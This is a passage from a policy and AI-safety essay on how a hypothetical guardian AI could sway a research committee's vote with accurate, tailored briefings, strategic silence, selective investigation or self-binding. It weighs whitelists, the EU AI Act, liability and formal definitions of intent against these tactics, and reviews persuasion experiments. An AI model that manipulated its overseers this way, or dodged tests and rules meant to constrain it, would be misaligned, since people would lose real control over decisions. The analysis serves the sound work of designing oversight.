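Arbital's entry ends by suggesting something similar, which is to keep an AI inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies", so that whatever the designers have not permitted is forbidden. For a guardian, the list might be a few standard warnings with blanks for the place, the hazard, its probability and the date by which somebody must act. A drafter can read every message on a short list like this, whereas a list of prohibitions would be incomplete because nobody can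 list every way to steer a committee.

Even a short list of choices can leave the guardian a lot of influence. Suppose the standard warning leaves it four. It may give the probability as a percentage or as "one in so many", put the worst case at the top or the bottom, compare the risk with a road accident or an old epidemic, and name the programme or only its field. Together, these choices allow 16 different accurate messages.

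On average, the best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In the earlier model, one standard deviation equals 0.5 in log-odds, so choosing the best of 16 messages for each member raises her log-odds of voting for closure by 0.88. Her chance of doing so rises from 50% to about 71%, and the chance of a majority rises to about 91%. Limiting the guardian to a list of 16 removes more than 99.8% of the 10,000 messages but lowers its chance of winning by less than nine percentage points. Even shorter lists leave it some advantage.

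| What the guardian may choose for each member | Chance that a member votes to close | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 10,000 messages | 87% | 99.7% |
| The best of 16 messages | 71% | 91% |
| The better of two messages | 57% | 67% |
| Whether to send the only permitted message | 55% | 62% |
| Nothing, because the facts fix the message | 50% | 50% |

(The fourth row assumes that a member who receives nothing stays at 50%. In the last row, the message may still change votes, but on average it favours neither side.)

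The drafter could also require the guardian to send all nine members the same message. If their reactions are unrelated, words that win over one member may put off another, and choosing the best of 16 messages for the whole group gives the guardian only about a 67% chance of a majority. If all nine react alike, the chance returns to 91%. This rule therefore protects a varied committee better than a like-minded one.

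The only complete protection in the table comes from having the facts determine the message. A smoke alarm works this way. It can wake a whole street, but it cannot choose what to signal or when, so it cannot use its warnings to get anything else. A guardian with the same restriction might send a particular form whenever the yearly chance of a release passed 1%.

The guardian would probably have to estimate that chance itself. If the research programme's true risk were 0.9%, a guardian that wanted it closed would only have to report 1.1%. Even a narrow clause forbids such a lie, but perhaps nobody else could calculate the risk well enough to catch it. The guardian could also influence the vote with honest estimates, by choosing what to investigate. If it inspected this programme closely in the week before the vote and left rival programmes alone, it would find more to report about this one.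 So the rule would have to specify what the guardian investigates and when, as well as what it may say.

Fixed warnings also have drawbacks. A new kind of catastrophe may fit none of the forms, and a laboratory director may ignore a form that a conversation would have persuaded her to take seriously. Allowing the guardian to argue with her afterward would again let it choose its own words, but if it may not argue, some catastrophes will happen that a guardian free to say more could have prevented. The committee also could no longer ask the guardian anything the list did not anticipate.

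### Rules about how the guardian persuades

A designer who wants the guardian to hold conversations might regulate its methods of persuasion and ignore the results. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harm from the outcome of persuasion from harm in the process, and argues that existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes. A sound process can still lead to a terrible outcome, as when good evidence persuades someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. Manipulation, on many accounts, wrongs a person even when the outcome is good.

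They define rational persuasion by AI as output likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving her relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to change her beliefs, preferences or behaviour by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage how she makes decisions. Neither definition depends on what the AI intended or whose act followed.

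A rule against manipulation in this sense would cover some conduct that the legal doctrines miss. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose the guardian tells one member that keeping the programme risks three lives, and tells another, who reacts differently, that closing it would protect three. Both statements are accurate and both members are free, informed adults, but the guardian chose each wording to exploit a known bias. El-Sayed and colleagues might well count that as manipulation.

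The guardian has to use some wording, though, and an accurate sentence about risk usually describes either a loss or a gain. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client solid evidence about exercise and also shames him about his body.

One possible safeguard is a classifier, a program that labels text as manipulative or not. Suppose the guardian has 10,000 accurate briefings for each member, and a classifier rejects 99% of them. If its verdicts are unrelated to how persuasive a briefing is, about 100 remain for each member, and the guardian can still expect to win 97% of the time. A classifier that rejected exactly the more persuasive half would leave the guardian with almost no advantage. But it would be measuring persuasive force, so it would presumably also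 reject a good warning about a freezer.

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Under certain conditions, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act forbids marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on certain sexual images to Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change the wording on manipulation.

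The techniques must have the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must thereby cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban suits a guardian better than the criminal law does in several respects. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban can apply even if no human intended any manipulation, because a system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they got better ratings from people during training. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the guardian could not escape it simply by announcing that it favours closure. In one of the Commission's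 examples, which is quite close to the tailored briefings, an AI system uses an individual's personal data to write highly persuasive messages and influences her choices to the point of significant harm.

The first problem is that "appreciably impairing" is hard to apply to a committee member who has read an accurate and complete briefing, because she is better informed than she was before. To find that the guardian had impaired her ability to decide, a regulator would have to look for something wrong with her understanding or self-control, much as the English and German courts do. It would also be hard for the regulator to say that she was unable to resist, because about one in eight members who receive the best of 10,000 briefings still vote to keep the programme.

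It is also hard to show that she would otherwise have decided differently. In the model, 87 of every 100 members who receive such a briefing vote for closure, and 50 would have done so anyway. So if a member voted for closure, the chance that the briefing made the difference is 37 in 87, or about 43%. For the meeting as a whole, the chance is just under 50%. (Both figures assume that no briefing turns a vote for closure into a vote against.) These chances might be high enough for the European Commission, which requires only a "plausible causal link". But a court that had to find that the guardian more likely than not changed the result would have to clear it, even if it had been almost certain to win the vote.

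The word "purposefully" also brings back questions about intent. Under the guidelines, a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques if its maker has taken suitable precautions. The guardian's defenders would call the closure incidental to answering questions. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, because fines for breaking them can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Closing a research programme may not be significant harm either.

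A guardian that influenced people gradually would be even harder to catch. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent manipulation through a long series of seemingly insignificant conversations. His main concern is therapy chatbots that reinforce a user's low mood over months or years. He also points to growing evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI can deepen their trust in it. If so, a guardian might become more persuasive by openly declaring its preference.

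Burtell and Woodside considered banning persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, requiring them to be truthful, and offering legal remedies. They concluded that none of these would be airtight. The guardian in the committee example already satisfies two of them, because it identifies itself and everything it says is true.

### Liability without intent

If the guardian's intentions are so hard to establish, the law could use rules that don't depend on them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that requires intent might let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also require the people who design, maintain and use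 the program to take reasonable care, even where a human doing what the program did would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose.

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors of online threats must show that the speaker was at least aware that others might take his words as threats of violence. Without that requirement, people unsure of the legal line might not say things they had a right to say. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason for examining a person's state of mind does not apply to present AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

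This is convincing for a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to real people, one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples, but less so for a guardian. A guardian that follows its clause will say less the more the clause attributes to it, so a broad rule would silence it even if it felt no fear. The people who needed its warning would suffer. Ayres and Balkin do consider listeners, and deny that their interest in hearing an AI justifies a test of subjective intent. But they were discussing defamation, where silence does much less harm than it does when a virus is about to escape.

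The presumption also relies on foreseeability. It attributes too much to the guardian if a court goes by what the guardian can foresee, and too little if the court goes by what a reasonable person can foresee. Removing intent from the test therefore still leaves courts to choose between over-attribution and under-attribution.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the concept of intent but ascribe it to machines more selectively. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persist in goals and develop their own strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. This approach seems more accurate for a guardian that wants a programme closed, but someone would still have to decide which of the many results the guardian foresaw were intended.

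Ayres and Balkin have two other ideas that fit a guardian better. One is that an AI doing the work of a fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, should have to meet the same high standard as a human. Fiduciaries must put their clients' interests before their own. A lawyer would break that duty if she picked out true facts to steer her client towards a deal that she wanted for herself, even if the client was a competent adult who understood every word. If the guardian owed the committee the same duty, it would break it by choosing briefings because they led to closure. But somebody would have to detect the breach, and the guardian's duty to the committee might conflict with its duty to prevent catastrophes.

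Their other idea concerns copyright. A generative model can produce endless new works, so they think it makes little sense for courts to compare each one with an original. They would let an AI company claim fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as installing and updating filters.

A regulator could treat a guardian's makers in the same way. It could check whether they had kept the list of messages short, made the choice between messages depend on the facts, and removed any reward for changing votes, instead of asking who closed the research programme. It could make these checks before the guardian spoke to anyone, without predicting how any committee member would react. Even then, the threat of liability would restrain the guardian only through its makers, and only while they could still change how it worked.

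## Whether intent and responsibility can be defined precisely enough for a machine

Regulators can inspect a guardian before its release, but nobody can check every sentence it will later send. It would help if the guardian could test its own plans against the non-interference clause and drop those that fail. To do that, it needs definitions of intent and responsibility that are exact enough to calculate with. Without them, it has to approximate what a judge would decide, and an optimiser will tend to find the places where the approximation is wrong.

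English judges have mostly declined to define intent. In *Moloney*, a murder case from the 1980s, Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to elaborate on the word and to "leave it to the jury's good sense". Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, considers this a barrier to programming a legally sound definition. He also sees an advantage over human cases. The trial judge in *Moloney* told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended, but an investigator with access to an algorithm can do roughly that.

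### Votes as equations

The most exact definitions use causal models. A causal model consists of variables, which stand for things that could have been otherwise, and equations, which describe how each variable depends on others. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a simple model of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. A is 1 if somebody pulls the lever, F is 1 if the five die, and S is 1 if the single person dies; each is otherwise 0. The equations are F = 1 − A and S = A. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller sets a variable by hand, which is called an intervention, and solves the remaining equations.

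In the committee's case, A is the set of briefings the guardian sends. Each member's vote depends on A and on everything else that affects her, such as her temperament and what she read last week. The programme closes if at least five members vote to close it.

This model departs from English law because it treats a vote as depending on a briefing in the same way that the water in Glanville Williams's kettle depends on the stove. Ashton leaves the doctrine of the intervening act out of his definitions because he finds it hard to express in causal terms. A non-interference clause may work better without the doctrine, because the doctrine allows the guardian to send tailored briefings.

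### Responsibility as a failure to make the outcome less likely

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that an AI system could use while making decisions. An agent that does *a* is responsible for an outcome *o* if it meets two conditions:

- **Causal:** doing *a* caused *o*.
- **Epistemic:** some other available action *a′* satisfies either Pr(*o* | *a*) > Pr(*o* | *a′*), or Pr(*o* | *a*) = Pr(*o* | *a′*) and Pr(*a* causes *o*) > Pr(*a′* causes *o*).

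Pr(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent itself assigns to outcome *o* if it does *a*. So the agent is responsible for an outcome it caused if it believed it could have made the outcome less likely. It is also responsible if it could not have done that but could have made itself less likely to be the cause.

Beckers wanted to improve on two earlier accounts. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees asked only whether an agent had minimised its chance of causing the outcome. Beckers objects with the example of an assassin and a bomb with two switches. The assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb. The assassin turns on the second, which guarantees the explosion. He has raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But because of how the bomb is wired, he has lowered the chance that his own choice causes it from 60%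 to 40%, so Braham and van Hees would have to excuse him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look instead at how an act changes the chance of the outcome. This works for the bomb but not for a firing squad of ten reliable marksmen. No single marksman changes the prisoner's chance of dying, so nobody would be responsible. Beckers compares Pr(*a* causes *o*) with Pr(*a′* causes *o*) to deal with such cases.

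His test of causation also works for committee decisions. An action directly causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome, and the rest of the set would not guarantee it alone. An action can also cause an outcome through a chain of such links, provided that at least one alternative action would not have produced the outcome through the same chain. Any five votes for closure guarantee it, but four do not. The briefings therefore caused the closure if they switched even one vote to favour it, whether the final count was five to four or eight to one.

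This makes causation much easier to establish. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the best of 10,000 briefings had changed the meeting's result was just under 50%, but the chance that they had changed at least one of the five votes for closure is about 94%.

### The reason for choosing one message over another

An agent can be responsible for an outcome it did not intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what an agent intends by its reasons for preferring one action to another. In one example, Alice waters her plants. She intends them to grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would be no less keen to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed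 anyway.

Put in symbols and simplified to a single choice, an agent that does *a* intends *o* if there are an alternative *a′* and a set of outcomes Y, including *o*, such that

E[U | *a*] ≤ E[U | *a′*, with Y fixed as it would be after *a*]

and no smaller part of Y would do. E[U | *a*] is the utility that the agent expects from doing *a*. The inequality means that *a′* would be at least as good as *a* if it came with the outcomes in Y.

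Closure is worth 10 points, as before, and the guardian expects 9.97 points from its best briefings and 5 from random ones. If random briefings were guaranteed to lead to closure as often as the best ones, they would also be worth 9.97 points, so the guardian intends the closure.

This gives the definition of purpose that seemed to be missing. Random briefings would also have answered the members' questions, so answering those questions cannot be the guardian's reason for preferring tailored briefings.

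The definition also applies to a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. A guardian that spent ten years making its readers slightly more cautious to win one vote would intend to win that vote, even if no single answer made much difference and every answer was true. By contrast, Krook finds that definitions of manipulation in medicine, politics and law all involve some form of deception or trickery.

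### Side effects that are almost certain

Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. Alice might feel that Bob has got off lightly, and under *Woollin* a court can find that a defendant intended a result he merely foresaw as virtually certain. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, translates oblique intent into the language of causal models. An agent obliquely intends a side effect *x* of doing *a* if it directly intends some other result *y* and either

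Pr(*x* | *a*) > C or Pr(*x* | *a* and *y*) > C

where C is a threshold such as 95%.

Ashton's example is a plane owner who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance and does not care whether the passengers die. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the probability that they die given that he plants it, Pr(*x* | *a*), is far below the threshold for oblique intent. But if the bomb explodes as he hopes, the passengers will almost certainly die, so Pr(*x* | *a* and *y*) exceeds the threshold and he obliquely intends their deaths. This test is practical because an investigator can apply it without knowing how much the agent values each outcome.

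The formula doesn't require the action to cause the side effect. If the committee is certain to close the programme anyway, and a guardian wishes a member good morning to cheer her up, then under the formula the guardian obliquely intends the closure. The verbal definition in Ashton's other paper avoids this by requiring causation.

### Three ways to influence the vote

The definitions give different verdicts on three things the guardian might do.

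- It sends **tailored briefings**, raising the chance of closure from 50% to 99.7%.
- It gives a **freezer warning**. A freezer in the programme's own laboratory is about to release a deadly virus, and the guardian says so in plain words. It would do this even if the warning made closure less likely, but it foresees that the chance of closure will rise from 50% to 99%.
- It chooses **silence**. Eight members are evenly split, and the ninth wrongly believes that a similar programme abroad killed someone. Nobody asks the guardian about it. Closure is 97% likely if it says nothing and 40% likely if it corrects her, which would cost it nothing.

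The alternatives for comparison are random accurate briefings, no warning, and correcting the member. In each case the programme closes, the guardian's choice changes at least one vote, and the threshold for oblique intent is 95%.

| What the guardian does | Responsible for closure (Beckers) | Intends closure (Ward and colleagues) | Obliquely intends closure (Ashton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored briefings | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its direct aim was only to answer questions |
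| Freezer warning | Yes | Depends on what it gains from closure | Yes |
| Silence | Yes | Yes, if it stays silent to get closure | Only if it directly intends something else by its silence |

All three definitions can cover the tailored briefings, an improvement on the doctrines of criminal law, which do not. They do much worse with the freezer warning, which a sensible clause should allow. Under Beckers's definition, the guardian is responsible for the closure because it could have made closure less likely by keeping quiet about the virus. Ashton's threshold also covers the ruined hotels and the lost parliamentary seat from the earlier example, if the guardian foresees them clearly enough.

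Ward and colleagues' definition gives the stranger result that the guardian can intend the closure even though it would have given the warning for the repair alone. Suppose that preventing the release is worth 1,000 points, closure is worth 10, and the warning is certain to get the freezer repaired and 99% likely to bring about closure. The guardian then expects 1,009.9 points from warning. If somebody guaranteed the repair, silence would still leave a 50% chance of closure and be worth only 1,005 points. Silence becomes as good as warning only if somebody guarantees both the repair and the 99% chance of closure, so the definition counts the closure as intended.

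If giving the warning lowered the guardian's score by at least 4.9 points, a guaranteed repair alone would make silence as good as warning, and the guardian would no longer count as intending the closure. It seems wrong for the verdict to depend on how many points a warning loses. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the guardian no credit for closure, as a path-specific objective does.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer another way to excuse the warning. They measure blame by degrees, starting with the difference that an action makes to the chance of the outcome and reducing it if the alternative would have been costly. Their example is Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and whom most people would not blame for Tom's death. The degree of blame for doing *a* instead of *a′* is

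[Pr(*o* | *a*) − Pr(*o* | *a′*)] × (N − extra cost of *a′*) / N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. (Negative differences and negative extra costs count as zero.) If N is 1,000 and the drafter puts the cost of silence about the virus at 900, the guardian's degree of blame for warning instead of staying silent is 0.49 × 0.1, or about 0.05. Random briefings cost no more than tailored ones, so its degree of blame for tailoring is about 0.5. This separates the two cases well, but the drafter had to choose both the costs and N.

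Silence is difficult for a different reason. A causal model has no equivalent of the criminal law's duty to act, so silence is just another value of A. This helps when the guardian leaves an error uncorrected to win a vote. But a guardian that knows a great deal is silent about almost everything. If its silence counts as a cause, then under Beckers's definition it would be responsible for every divorce and bankruptcy it could have made less likely by speaking up.

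A clause based only on intention would be too narrow in other cases. Suppose the guardian frightens a whole country about laboratories to get a few freezers checked, and foresees that the committee will close the programme as a result. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the guardian does not intend the closure if it gains nothing from it. The clause would then leave the guardian free to override any decision whose outcome it did not care about.

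### Choosing what to compare

The verdicts in the table depend on which alternatives an action is compared with. Beckers compares it with everything else the agent could have done. If the guardian can find briefings that give closure a 99.7% chance, it can presumably also find accurate briefings that give closure only a 0.3% chance. So if it sends random briefings, which give closure a 50% chance, and the programme closes, the guardian is responsible as long as the briefings changed a vote, because it could have made closure far less likely. The guardian is also responsible if the programme survives, since it could have made survival less likely.

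The guardian could avoid responsibility for closure by campaigning as hard as possible against it. It would then be responsible for the programme's survival.

Ward and colleagues' definition can run into the same problem. A guardian that wants closure would rather send random briefings than hostile ones because random briefings lead to closure more often. But their definition, like the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition it builds on, compares the agent's choice with a reference set of alternatives, and somebody can keep that set small. Ashton notes that the reference is often doing nothing.

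For a guardian, the drafter might allow comparison only with a random accurate answer. Tailored briefings, but not random ones, would then count as interference. This seems right, but it depends on the drafter's decision that a random accurate answer does not interfere with the committee. For the freezer warning, a random answer about another subject would be useless, and silence would be deadly. The drafter would need a different comparison there, perhaps with the plainest possible warning, and others for elections, private advice and questions from children.

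The choice of comparison also affects what a court would find after a vote. Ward and colleagues say that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would have happened whatever it did. If a court compares the tailored briefings only with random ones, about half of the closures would have happened anyway, so the guardian did not intentionally cause them. If the court compares them with hostile briefings, almost none of the closures would have happened anyway. The guardian's task is easier when it plans, because it only needs to know that it is choosing the briefings to close the programme.

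### Looking inside the guardian

Someone also has to supply the causal model, which for the committee means an equation for how each member reacts to each possible briefing. Nobody except perhaps the guardian has such equations. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible in practice, even for an agent that plays a simple video game.

An inspector who relied on the guardian's own model would have to trust that model. Ashton points out that an algorithm might misjudge how likely a result is to avoid intending it, or might never predict the result at all. He notes that courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but it is harder to say what an algorithm ought to have known than what a person ought to.

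Some systems learn which actions earn rewards without building a model of why. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such a system can intend anything. It uses a legal philosopher's account, in which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward can plausibly stand in for wanting, but the paper acknowledges that applying the word "belief" to a system with no model of the world may be a stretch. If the guardian used such a system to write its letters, an inspector might find no prediction about the committee in it.

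Ashton's definitions require the agent to have had a choice, and he notes that an algorithm might evade them by deliberately narrowing its future choices to one. The guardian could bind itself in January to send whichever briefing best favours closure, then claim in June that it had no alternative. Ashton addresses this with a definition of ulterior intent, which covers a commitment to do something later and would let a court judge the guardian by what it intended in January.

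Ward and colleagues suggest a way to test intention without looking inside the system. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to seek emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

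In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But it may have failed to recognise the instructions until he named the explosive, or the added sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

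An inspector could run the same test on the guardian by telling it that the committee has already decided on closure and checking whether it still tailors its briefings. If it stops, it was probably tailoring them to win the vote. If it continues, the inspector learns little, because a guardian this good at predicting people might have recognised the test.

Later researchers have used the definition without settling these problems. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's structure. This might suit a regulator, who can ask why the makers rewarded the guardian for closure without needing to know why it chose a particular sentence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that consensus on a formal definition of intention is "an open problem", and recalls that a standard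 textbook's authors called the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

German judges work in almost the opposite way to these formulas. In the suicide cases of 2023 and 2025, the Federal Court of Justice made control depend on all the circumstances and left judges to evaluate free responsibility. One could write a causal model of either case afterwards, but most of the judges' work was deciding which facts mattered and what a free decision would have looked like. A drafter who gives the guardian a formula has to make those decisions in advance. That might be possible for nine people, one vote and a short list of permitted answers, but it is hard to imagine doing it for everything a guardian might say in a year.

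## What experiments show about AI persuasion and about systems acting through people

The committee example depends on two factual claims. The first is that an AI can be much more persuasive than people, and the second is that a system searching for ways to reach its objective will find ones that involve acting through people. Either could be true without the other, since a very persuasive AI might not try to get round a rule, while an unpersuasive one might keep trying and fail. Researchers have gathered evidence on both claims, though every system they studied was far weaker than a guardian AI, and none had a guardian's mandate.

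### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

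| Persuader | Preparation | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
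| Leading AI models | An instruction to argue with information | 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

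In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) warns that decisions about a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

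An AI with this lead would strain the parity assumption, but perhaps not much more than a champion debater does. The debaters beat the ordinary workers by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6. Courts already apply the same rules to champion debaters and poor speakers. Linch also mentions a review of seven older studies that found no significant difference between language models and people. Linch guesses that current AI falls somewhere between an average person and an average professional, if persuasion includes things like building relationships and starting mass movements.

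### Why the AI won

The AI models in these experiments seem to have won mainly by saying more, whereas the guardian in the committee example wins because it can predict how each member will react. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in one condition, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

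This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit a guardian's influence directly. A cap on length and speed removed the systems' whole advantage, and nobody had to define manipulation or decide whose opinion the result was. But that advantage came from the volume of text the systems produced. The cap would do much less against a system that could persuade people with 54 well-chosen words.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had already pointed to volume. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be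 the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Using information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added only 0.4 points.

Every model could already adapt to what its partner typed, so that last figure measures only the added effect of giving a model information about the person. That information was limited to a short questionnaire, so the figure does not quite show that tailoring is useless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting, since Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

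One part of the 2025 study resembles the guardian's search through 10,000 briefings. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, which the researchers had trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted which draft would persuade the participant most, and the participant received that draft. This added 2.3 points with openly available models and only about 0.6 with leading commercial ones.

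In the invented calculation, picking the best of ten messages added 18 points. The real drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter that much, or the predictions may have been poor. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest similarity as a reason for the weaker result with commercial models. None of these experiments compared a system's predictions about individuals with a human's, so they don't show superhuman prediction, the ability the committee example relies on most.

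The more persuasive systems were often less accurate. The fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A guardian that always told the truth might therefore lose very little persuasive power, especially if it knew more relevant truths than anyone else.

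These models persuaded most effectively by supplying information, which is a problem for the doctrine of the intervening act. If the information is accurate, the most persuasive system may also leave people best informed, and the doctrine will then be especially likely to excuse it. If the information is false, the doctrine might help, but only if somebody notices the falsehood. In the debater experiments, participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

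### From an average effect to one person's vote

An AI can be more persuasive than experts on average without controlling anyone. An average rise of 12.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 13 points, or that about one person in eight went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the rest didn't move. Researchers cannot tell which from the average alone, and they cannot observe how the same person would have answered both with and without the conversation.

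Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. So slightly more than half of the opponents did not change sides, even after talking to an AI that was more persuasive than any of the champions.

But suppose that all nine committee members oppose closure, and that each independently has a 48% chance of changing sides. The chance of a majority for closure is then about 45%. If each member's chance of changing sides is instead 34%, the rate for the most successful human group, the chance of a majority is about 16%. The AI's advantage over that group therefore almost triples the chance of winning the vote, even though each member is still more likely than not to resist.

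The next table compares some measured effects with the invented ones. It again assumes that each member starts with a 50% chance of voting for closure, and it treats a one-point rise in agreement as a one-percentage-point rise in that chance. This is crude, because someone who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale would presumably still vote no.

| Influence on each member | Shift (points) | Chance that a member votes to close | Chance of a majority |
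|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: best of 10,000 messages | 37 | 87% | 99.7% |
| Invented: best of ten messages | 18 | 68% | 88% |
| Measured: conversation with an AI | 12.9 | 63% | 79% |
| Measured: conversation with an elite debater | 8.3 | 58% | 70% |
| Measured: a 200-word message from an AI | About 7 | 57% | 67% |
| Measured: extra effect of choosing among 12 or more replies | 2.3 | 52% | 56% |
| Measured: conversation with an AI, months later | 1.9 | 52% | 55% |
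| Measured: extra effect of information about the person | 0.4 | 50% | 51% |

The guardian's briefings are written messages, so the fifth row is probably a fairer comparison than the third. In that row, a persuader that starts with an even chance still wins two votes in three.

The row for months later comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their earlier participants, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months before. The AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also did not detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The fading matters a good deal for a guardian that wants to shift public opinion over ten years, since it would have to keep talking, but much less for one that briefs a committee on the morning of the vote.

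Voting is also an act, and people do not always act on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, which the participants could then sign with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign that the approaches that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, filling the conversation with information about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7.

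Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A persuader may therefore do best to leave its opponents alone. If three members who favour closure tend to miss meetings, the guardian might win the vote by getting them to attend, without changing anyone's mind about the programme.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

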